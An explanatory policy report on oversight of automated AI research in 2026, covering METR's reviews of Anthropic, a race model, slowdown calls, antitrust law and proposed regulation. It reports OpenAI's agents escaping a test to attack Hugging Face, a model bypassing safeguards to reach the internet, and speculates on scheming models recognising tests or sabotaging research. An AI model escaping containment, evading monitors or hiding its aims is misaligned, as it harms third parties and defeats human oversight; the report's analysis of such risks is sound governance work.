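METR's reviews caught problems and did not simply repeat what Anthropic had said. In April METR gave Anthropic a second version of its first review, because it expected the company to correct the miscounted survey. In November it published a number that Anthropic had left out. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions about the pace of research matched his own. Five days after METR published those conclusions, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It had already told investors on 2 November that it might do so very soon, so METR may not have caused the change.

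Anthropic nevertheless decided what METR could read and how much control the company would keep over the results.

| Review published | Models covered | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Opus 4.6 and weaker models | The report, extra internal documents and answers to questions | Could veto the review or redact sensitive information |
| 20 October | Models in the August report | The internal risk report only | Could veto the review or redact any part |
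| 5 November | Models as of 15 July | The private report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information |

Anthropic redacted nothing in the first two reviews and didn't use its veto. The terms have also improved. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reports in Nihon Jiji Shimbun that Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team. Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis.

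A month earlier, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that such an arrangement could not work. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives, and that METR isn't independent enough. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to refuse the audit.

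METR's reviews are some evidence against the charge that it can't be independent, since a reviewer that wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have called its report far from adequate. Gyges's objection about authority is harder to answer. METR couldn't delay a release or restrict the use of a model inside the company, and Anthropic had no obligation to follow its advice. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, can now demand an outside review of the risk reports, but in August The Next Web noted that it hadn't asked for one, whereas a compulsory audit would happen without a request from anyone at Anthropic.

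Timing is a problem even for a reviewer with full access. Anthropic's staff use new models in their research before public release, so a model can help build its successor while METR is still assessing it. A review before internal use would be much more useful against this danger than one before public release. It would also be harder, because reviewers would have less experience of the model to draw on, and a company racing its competitors would have to wait for the review.

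Much of what METR found supports the verification view. People wrote the biased survey question, miscounted the answers and chose the reassuring phrase, and competent readers with access to the documents could catch all of it. But the October review describes a problem that more access to documents may not solve. Anthropic can't show METR proof that its models are aligned if it has none, and for now both are relying on the models being too weak for this to matter.

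## Competition between AI companies and the 2026 calls to slow down

If a company let outside reviewers examine each new model before its own staff could use it, any rival that skipped this step would gain on it. The company's leaders might want the review and still decide against it, because if they waited alone, they would fall behind and the research that worried them would go ahead at a company they probably trust less.

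More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 that makes much the same point. It asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI among the signatories. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories accepted that no company could realistically slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

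An earlier appeal, in which the Future of Life Institute asked every AI company in 2023 to pause training for six months, had ignored this problem. Tens of thousands of people signed the appeal, but no company paused. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no company could be confident the others would follow, and that each might also have thought itself more careful than its rivals.

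### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put this situation into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score wins:

score = c − s

Precautions therefore reduce a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

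Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two companies have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose full safety, its score would be −0.3, and the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.8. The follower would choose to win, because winning would be worth almost 0.8 to it, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.5. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety until the follower would gain nothing by beating it.

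This happens when the leader's safety reaches 0.4. To win, the follower would then have to go below 0.2, which makes winning worth just under 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 0.2, so the follower has no reason to race. The leader wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. In general, up to a maximum of 1:

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
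|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

Both companies would do better if the follower could make a believable promise not to race, because the leader could then take every precaution. The outcome would be worth 1 to the leader instead of 0.4, and 0.5 to the follower instead of 0.2.

More competitors usually raise the chance of disaster. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, enmity is 0.5 and every team knows the others' capabilities, the average chance is 42% with two teams, 53% with three and 67% with five.

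Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information also increases the danger. With the same numbers, two teams that knew nobody's capability, not even their own, would both choose total safety. This complicates the case for companies publishing more. In September Anthropic reported how much of its research Claude was leading and, as Fortune notes, encouraged its competitors to share similar figures. A company that learns from such figures that it is close behind has more reason to cut corners on safety. But the model doesn't include a government or public that could use the figures to restrain companies, and in it only information about capability adds to the danger. Companies that could check each other's precautions would find it easier to trust a promise not to race.

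### How well the model fits AI companies

The leading companies seem to be close together. In November Amodei wrote that American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", and in the model a small lead means low safety. Precautions also take time and money. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in September that safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) and monitoring "have significant costs".

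Enmity is harder to estimate. It may be fairly low between two American companies whose researchers move between them and know each other socially. It is probably much higher towards China, since Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

The model's least realistic assumption is that the race has a single finish line. AI companies release new models every few months, and a company that loses one round stays in business. It can then match a rival's good behaviour or retaliate against bad behaviour, and both make cooperation easier. Amodei hopes for what he calls a race to the top, in which safety helps a company win. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after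 a few people have done this. Amodei is describing his own company's strategy, and he concedes that it works best for a company in the lead, and such a company also speeds up the whole field.

Teams in the model also know exactly how safe they are. A real company might believe its safety level is 0.8 when it is actually 0.5, because nobody has checked the work. A company can also do harm without winning the competition. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before OpenAI had released the AI model that most of them ran on.

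Capability is fixed in the model, but with automated research, a company that skips review now can gain a lead later. If it uses an unreviewed AI system to help develop the next one, it may be further ahead by the time a careful rival has finished its review.

### What companies have done under pressure

OpenAI still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, despite the difficulty of checking its work. The share of OpenAI's research computing that goes to running models for internal coding rose a hundredfold in six months, and Piper adds that this was much faster than the growth in its computing for customers. The rise may be less dramatic than it sounds, because a share can grow that much only if it starts at 1% or less. Piper also quotes Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, who said that the "vast majority" of his company's work is internal software engineering.

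Pachocki wrote in September that "as the systems become more capable, the results become harder to interpret". In the same essay he said he strongly expected the current speed of progress to continue into recursive self-improvement. If he is right on both points, OpenAI will have more results to check, and they will be harder to check.

Companies have sometimes cut safety work when rivals were close. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate some new models, down from months. People familiar with the tests blamed pressure to release quickly and stay competitive. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both accounts could be true. Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training possibly unsafe models, but that change did not shorten its tests.

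OpenAI has also recently delayed training after failures that were hard to ignore. Altman said the Hugging Face attack forced OpenAI to pause its own training. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them bypassed security safeguards and got onto the internet.

Anthropic's delay is more interesting because, Amodei says, no incident prompted it. On 30 November he announced that the company would put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic will use the time to improve the models' alignment and protect their weights from theft. Anthropic has also held back the general release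 of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, on top of the dozens already moved. The day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

In June Anthropic had said it expected to slow down if its rivals verifiably did so too, and that a pause by one company would only change who was in front. In November it delayed without waiting for that condition to be met. This is evidence against the most pessimistic view of the race, in which no company can ever risk waiting. It fits better with the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader uses its lead to improve safety, since Anthropic was at or near the front. A long delay by a company that was clearly behind would be stronger evidence that companies can be cautious despite competition.

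### What Amodei proposed in September

On 12 September Amodei called on companies to improve AI more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. The second is that the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that more capable agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to twelve months a group of such agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers.

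He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators time to confirm that they have done so. He didn't ask anyone to stop training. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

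The plan has three steps, with different conditions:

- *Embedded evaluators.* Each company gives an outside team such as METR ongoing access like an employee's, so that it can check safety practices and training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
- *Coordination in democracies.* Companies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says some of this would need government support because of the legal obstacles.
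- *Coordination with authoritarian governments.* This would happen only as far as countries can check that the others comply.

Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that he describes a range of possible agreements for the third step. A ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Shared testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. An agreement to limit the overall rate of AI development would be the hardest. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

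Altman called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Their quick agreement gives some support to the idea of a race to the top. Agreeing was also easy, because admitting evaluators doesn't oblige a company to train more slowly.

Amodei's best argument for evaluators is his admission about Anthropic's own reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that Ball (2026) highlights in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution thinks evaluators won't solve this problem by themselves. Until companies settle and publish the details, she says, the arrangement remains voluntary and under their control.

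Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, considers the cooperation between companies and countries that a slowdown would require "highly unrealistic" at present. The Trump administration had opposed a slowdown because it wanted to stay ahead of China. By November, though, Amodei could cite a White House accord that recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators, and a new hotline with China for reporting incidents.

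### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts usually apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits against its harms. They treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, without any weighing, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead points out that a joint pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

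The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. If each decides for itself, even under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk. A formal pact carries the most risk. As a middle option, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would test models and order a pause if one failed. That would be easier to defend than a pact, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's products.

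The law therefore obstructs the solution that the race model suggests. A promise not to race helps only if the other side can believe it, which requires firm commitments, checks and some penalty for cheating. Felstead notes that these features also prove that an agreement exists.

Courts may not accept the argument that the pause made everyone safer. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from engineers, who defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would endanger the public. Felstead thinks courts might treat AI companies more sympathetically because the risks of AI are catastrophic and fall on people outside the deal. A company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

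Amodei therefore wanted a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss certain safety questions. Constantin (2026) explains in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that governments would only have to permit the talks, not take part in them. The European Union has no equivalent because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004. Altman said he would welcome federal safety standards, but that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an exemption before working on safety. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

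In Buist v. Anthropic, filed on 18 September, four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to improve competing products more slowly. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the possible harm to paying subscribers. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports. It treats Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision not to wait as proof of intent. The complaint cites no leaked emails or secret meetings, and it doesn't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

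Much of this evidence seems weak. Anthropic had committed to evaluators on its own, and letting in an evaluator doesn't reduce output. Lehane's statement helps the subscribers more, because weeks of joint work are closer to an agreement, but its importance depends on whether the companies discussed safety methods or the pace of their products. If courts accepted the argument about the waiver, companies would learn that it is riskier to ask whether a conversation is legal than to keep quiet about it.

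Felstead opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI companies because the industry has real concentration problems and a loosely written exemption could hide ordinary collusion. An earlier Lawfare article proposed that federal regulators announce they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

Federal guidance would probably be enough to let companies share test methods or report incidents. It would offer less protection for a joint pause, since it doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop private lawsuits like this one. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires companies to stop at specified thresholds, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring.

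### Who gains from the claims

Anthropic had a lot of money at stake when it discussed how much its research was speeding up. Salvaggio notes that METR's estimate of doubled progress came out shortly before Anthropic's share offering, in which the company sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company that seems close to AI that improves itself can look far more valuable than one that sells a good coding tool. Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met its threshold for faster research, and its shares began trading nine days later.

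A company can also gain by understating its speed. In August, Anthropic's public wording made its acceleration look further from the safety threshold than its private estimate did, and crossing the threshold would have committed the company to extra precautions. A low figure may also keep regulators away, though it may attract fewer investors. But under the rules for selling shares, a company that hides a known risk from investors can face lawsuits later.

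The timing of METR's estimate is therefore only weak evidence that the estimate is too high. METR took no payment for it. If Anthropic had cared only about impressing investors, it might also have let METR publish more of the evidence. But the redactions protected Anthropic's lead over competitors, which shareholders also value.

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) also criticized the warnings, arguing in July that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that a few powerful companies in one country would agree on the standards and the maximum pace of development for everyone, under an antitrust waiver. Gomez competes with those companies, but his objection is still a good one, because a company that already has lawyers and a safety team can more easily afford to follow strict rules. In August, Fortune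 (2026) reported that Amodei had replied to such criticism by saying that institutions like the courts can keep power from concentrating.

Slowing down doesn't always hurt a company financially. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially for a stock that had fallen below its offer price the week before. OpenAI may be giving up more, since it said in September that it would not go public this year while it continued its safety efforts. A slowdown could also affect the wider economy. Axios estimates that about 40% of the US stock market now depends on optimism about AI.

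### Would ending the race remove the danger?

On the verification view, ending the race would help because companies would have time to check more of the work. They would still have to choose to do so, and even a company without rivals might prefer to use the money and computing power for new ideas. Some of the failures in 2026, such as the miscount in a survey of 16 people, had no obvious connection with competition. OpenAI hasn't said whether commercial haste influenced its decision to let the cybersecurity test continue after the first alert.

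The value of Anthropic's new waiting period depends heavily on how the company uses the time. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at improving later models. If it trains such a model every three months, its researchers will do without the newest one about 15% of the time, which is a real disadvantage. Two weeks is long enough to run many automatic tests but too short for an investigation like METR's, which took eleven weeks. Amodei calls the period an experiment that may grow longer, and he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

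People who fear a loss of control have a different reason to want more time. A slower pace would give researchers time to find out why models go wrong, and managers could keep a model they distrust away from research without fearing that a rival would overtake them. Less competition wouldn't by itself align a misaligned system, so how much a slowdown would help depends on whether researchers can solve the problem with a year or two of work. Amodei is optimistic about that, but nobody can yet test whether he is right.

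The race model leaves out this question because any team in it can make its system completely safe if it is willing to fall behind. If the best known methods reached a safety level of only 0.9, a trustworthy promise not to race would cut the chance of disaster in the earlier two-company example from 60% to 10%. The remaining 10% would come from not knowing how to make the system safe, and no agreement between companies could remove it.

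## Proposed and existing rules for automated AI research

AI companies that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, but a statute could require all of them to take the same precautions. In early December 2026 the US Congress had three serious proposals for regulating the most capable models, and California legislators had just introduced a stricter one. The European Union already had a law in force, though lawyers disagreed about whether it covered tests of unreleased models. Most of these rules would require someone to check a company's models or its work, as proponents of the verification view recommend. A few would limit the research itself, which makes more sense if checking might fail.

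### Who would do the checking

The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test each model before its release to the public or to the company's own staff. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider it the toughest of the three federal proposals. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, a description that fits the attack on Hugging Face well. Liability has the advantage of applying whether the cause was a misaligned system or careless staff.

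Three members of the House, one of them a Republican, released an outline of the bill on 19 November and then a discussion draft. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The emergency power would start almost at once, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill passed. If Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

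Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate. It would create a licensing system that requires companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026), Schiff had also called for a law requiring independent monitors inside every AI company.

Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. In August the administration asked companies to show it powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. A month later it still hadn't published its voluntary testing framework, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. A White House group called the SI Force has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside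 safety auditors.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the original version in July, hasn't put his name to the new one. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original as a system of audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size.

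All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Anthropic has circulated its own draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than today.

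The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would leave the testing to independent verification organisations instead of government staff. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, defends this choice, arguing that adequate tests don't exist yet and that licensed private verifiers would attract the money and talent to invent them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, says a government team could be faster and more independent than a new private industry because there are only about five frontier companies.

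Government evaluators seem better in principle because a company can't choose or dismiss them, but the government has few. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes the Commerce Department's testing centre, long known as CAISI, as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. The centre is supposed to be independent, but according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

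A strict evaluation rule can become a formality if the evaluator lacks the capacity to do the work on time. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a framework that requires a government evaluation before a model is released but lets the company go ahead if the evaluator misses a deadline. If the agency were overworked, companies could release models without a completed evaluation.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims still rest on evaluations by AI companies or by private auditors they have picked. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, which would at least stop companies from choosing their own.

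A law also has to specify how deep an audit must go, or a few days with documents selected by the company might satisfy it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the company controlling what METR could publish, fell well short of the top level. The levels have no legal force unless a law or contract adopts them. Even a deep audit of a company's safety claims might not establish whether its researchers understand their agents' code, which is what comprehension audits test.

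### Models that never reach the public

Companies do much of their automated research with internal models, so a rule that applies at release may come months too late. Approval under the MONITOR Act would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked the Senate to require examination of models before internal as well as external deployment. The SAFE draft would do this, but the examination might still have come too late to prevent the attack by OpenAI's agents, which happened during a test of the kind companies run before deployment. Evaluators inside the company might have helped more than formal approval if they had seen the 27 June alert and had the authority to stop the test.

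The FRONTIER Act reaches internal models through reporting. IFP, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, lists three relevant duties in the July version. A developer would have to:

- publish how it reviews risk assessments when it decides to use a model internally;
- send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks of internal use;
- report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and state whether they involved internal use.

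These duties would help outsiders learn from an accident, but a company can't report an attack it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI was slow to notice this one.

Two existing state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require companies to publish safety frameworks that cover internal models. However, IFP says that neither law requires disclosures specific to automated research, and that neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack.

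Another federal bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026, would require companies to report some internal models based on their capabilities. It covers a model that "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. Capability is a better trigger for reporting than release, but a literal reading of "unprompted" might exclude most of the automated research that companies now do, because an engineer who tells Claude to run fifty experiments has prompted it.

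*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, an analysis of an earlier Senate bill, suggests requiring disclosure before training or before internal use. Otherwise, the government would learn what a model can do only when the company was ready to sell it. Disclosure before training would give the earliest warning, but nobody can predict very precisely at that point what the model will be able to do.

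### The EU's AI Act and the research exemption

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers. The Next Web reported that month that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

By mid-October, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's account of a Euronews report. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps before the end of the month.

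It isn't clear that the Act applies. In August, Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's reporting rules might not cover the model that did most of the work. The Act exempts a company's research, testing and development on a model before the company puts it on the market or into service. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests, which seems plausible for an unreleased model.

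The Commission would have several possible replies:

- The exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI meant its test to be isolated, but the agents ended up on another company's servers.
- Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.
- The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's *development*, as well as from its sale and use.

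The last reply matters most for automated research. The Act's preamble lists models "training other models" as a possible source of systemic risk, so its drafters had this sort of danger in mind. But if the duty covers development and the exemption excludes most development before release, a court may have to decide how to reconcile the two.

The preamble suggests that the rules shouldn't apply to a model that a company develops and uses only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product to others. Designing the company's next product might well count as essential, but running only speculative experiments might not.

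If the Commission's reading prevailed, the Commission would gain some authority over research inside companies without new legislation. If the companies' reading prevailed, the Act would barely restrict them until they released something, no matter how much of the work an internal model had done.

### Rules that limit the research

A limit could help even if nobody knew how to test models for hidden aims. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) tentatively proposes several designs. The simplest is a temporary pause on making models more capable, including internal ones, meant to last until the government can introduce a rule that lets training resume.

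One possible rule would divide up each company's computing power. A company might have to use at least 70% for serving outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, and third-party auditors would check the figures. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including developing more capable models.

Auditors would have trouble deciding what counts as safety research, since a method for making models more reliable may also make them more capable. Lifland and colleagues therefore suggest that the company publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%. The company could still use this research to improve its models, but its rivals would get the improvements too. This is a clever solution because it's much easier to check whether a company has published something than to judge why it did the work.

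Greenblatt's formula gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose a company now uses half its computing power for research and has to cut this to 5%, a tenfold reduction. If its researchers' labour stayed the same, progress would fall to 0.1^0.45, or about 35%, of its previous pace. It would probably fall further, because the agents that do much of the labour run on the same computers.

Lifland and colleagues' alternative is to let a company use a model for AI research only after a delay, perhaps nine months from the end of training. METR estimates that Anthropic now makes as much progress in nine months as it used to make in 18. A fixed delay therefore holds researchers back more as progress speeds up, which is useful in a rule meant to prevent an explosion. The delay also gives evaluators time to study a system before it has a chance to sabotage research or align its successor to itself. Nine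 months is far longer than Anthropic's own 14-day wait or the wait that Amodei wants in law.

On 7 December, California legislators introduced a package of bills that, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. One of the bills, SB 27, would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers use for frontier research and make them wait before using a new model for that research. Both rules would start on 1 April 2027, but the bill doesn't yet specify the cap or the length of the delay. From July 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services could limit the rate of progress in other ways.

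Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they criticise it in *Analyzing SB 27*. The delay applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training methods improve so quickly that a new model just under this limit might outperform the larger, older ones a company would be allowed to use. The company could then obey the delay without losing much speed. It might also let a startup do the research with the company's newest model, then find a way to get the results back.

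The bill would not require independent verification of companies' computing figures until October 2028, 18 months after the cap starts, and the regulator would have no power to audit them before then. Each developer could also choose how to count its computing operations.

The SAFE draft is less specific but could go further. It would let CAISI require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the resources used to develop models. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A growth limit would need a better measure of capability than anyone has now, since METR's estimate for Anthropic varied widely depending on the method.

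Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill that goes further still. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

Past state bills give little reason to expect these stricter proposals to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding bills failed, while more modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. However, the analysis ends in June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face and before the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown.

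### Deciding in advance where the line is

A rule against recursive self-improvement has to distinguish it from ordinary help with coding. Jackson addresses this problem in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, by asking which configurations of automated research call for stronger safeguards. The institute can only advise, so a company or regulator would have to adopt any distinction it proposed.

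A rule based on how a company's AI agents are configured is easier to apply than Anthropic's threshold, which depends on how fast research is progressing. A company knows whether its agents can start a large training run without a person's approval, but it may argue for months about whether research has become 1.9 or 2.1 times as fast. However, the company could comply with such a rule by having an employee approve everything the agents propose. To prevent this, the rule would have to require that the employee understand each decision and be free to refuse.

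IFP proposes that the government work out such thresholds before it needs them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff from the riskiest research to safety work or to deploying existing AI more widely. CAISI would write the guidelines with advice from companies and outside evaluators. IFP doesn't think automation justifies such a shift yet, but it reached that view before METR published its estimate.

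Most of IFP's 23 recommendations are preparations that would be worthwhile even if automated research turned out to be fairly harmless. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, enough for 184 staff, some of whom would work inside AI companies. It also wants the government and industry to build a data centre whose use outsiders could fully verify. Countries will find it easier to agree on limits if they can tell whether others are keeping to them.

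None of these recommendations had the force of law in December, and they are fairly mild compared with the danger that some of the companies' employees describe. But a government that waits for a crisis to prepare will have to choose between doing nothing and doing something crude, such as banning new data centres.

### Cost, secrecy and China

Limits on research could delay new medicines and economic growth as well as new dangers. IFP takes this drawback seriously, but replies that a company barred from some kinds of research could still use its chips to serve customers or develop applications in biology. This answers part of the objection, but scientists would still lose whatever a better model could have done, and a company that served more customers with an ageing model might earn less from each of them.

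Companies also object that outside checks could expose their methods to rivals, which is the reason Anthropic gave for redacting METR's evidence. IFP thinks the leading companies probably already know most of the general technical facts, so publishing them would change little. It accepts that some breakthroughs should stay secret and that some information should go only to the government. A confidential report protects trade secrets, but the public then has to trust the officials who read it.

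The hardest objection is that American rules could help China. IFP acknowledges that rules enforced only at home might put American companies at a disadvantage. Lifland and colleagues reply that slower American progress would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker models to learn from and less worth stealing. That is probably true while Chinese companies are behind and depend partly on American work, but a long enough American pause could help them catch up. IFP therefore combines its plans with tighter chip controls, which would give the United States a larger lead and so more time for caution.

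A regulator can also make mistakes or abuse its power. Lifland and colleagues concede this about the approach they consider ideal, in which outside assessors estimate the risk and the government sets a maximum, such as 1% existential risk per month. Officials who wanted to punish or favour a company could influence the estimate. Even if the estimates were accurate, a 1% monthly limit would allow a large risk over a year, about 11% (1 − 0.99¹²).

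### Where the two views part

People on both sides can support many of these measures, though they would expect different things from them.

| Measure | Against unchecked work | Against a misaligned system |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | Strong, if they can see alerts and records | Helpful, but a system may recognise tests |
| Approval before release | Covers finished products only | Too late for internal models |
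| Incident reports | Spread the lessons of known failures | Miss whatever the system hides |
| Cap on research computing | Leaves less new work to check | Buys time to study systems |
| Delay before a model does AI research | Gives reviewers time to finish | Keeps the newest system away from its successor |
| Limit on capability growth | Unnecessary if checks keep up | Useful even if checks find nothing |

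Both views give good reasons for embedded evaluators and a delay. Support for a limit on growth depends much more on whether one expects good checks to be enough. A company may have repeated its agents' main experiments, reviewed their code and tested the new model thoroughly, yet still not know what the model is pursuing or why it behaves well. This could be true even if its staff can explain every step of the training and the evaluators have found no serious fault.

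Someone who worries mainly about unchecked work would probably let the model start AI research under continued monitoring. They would say that the company has done what a careful organisation can do, and that it would be odd to hold AI to a standard of understanding that nobody in the field can meet. Someone who fears a loss of control would reply that a scheming model would have passed the same tests. They might keep the model away from research until someone could examine its aims directly.

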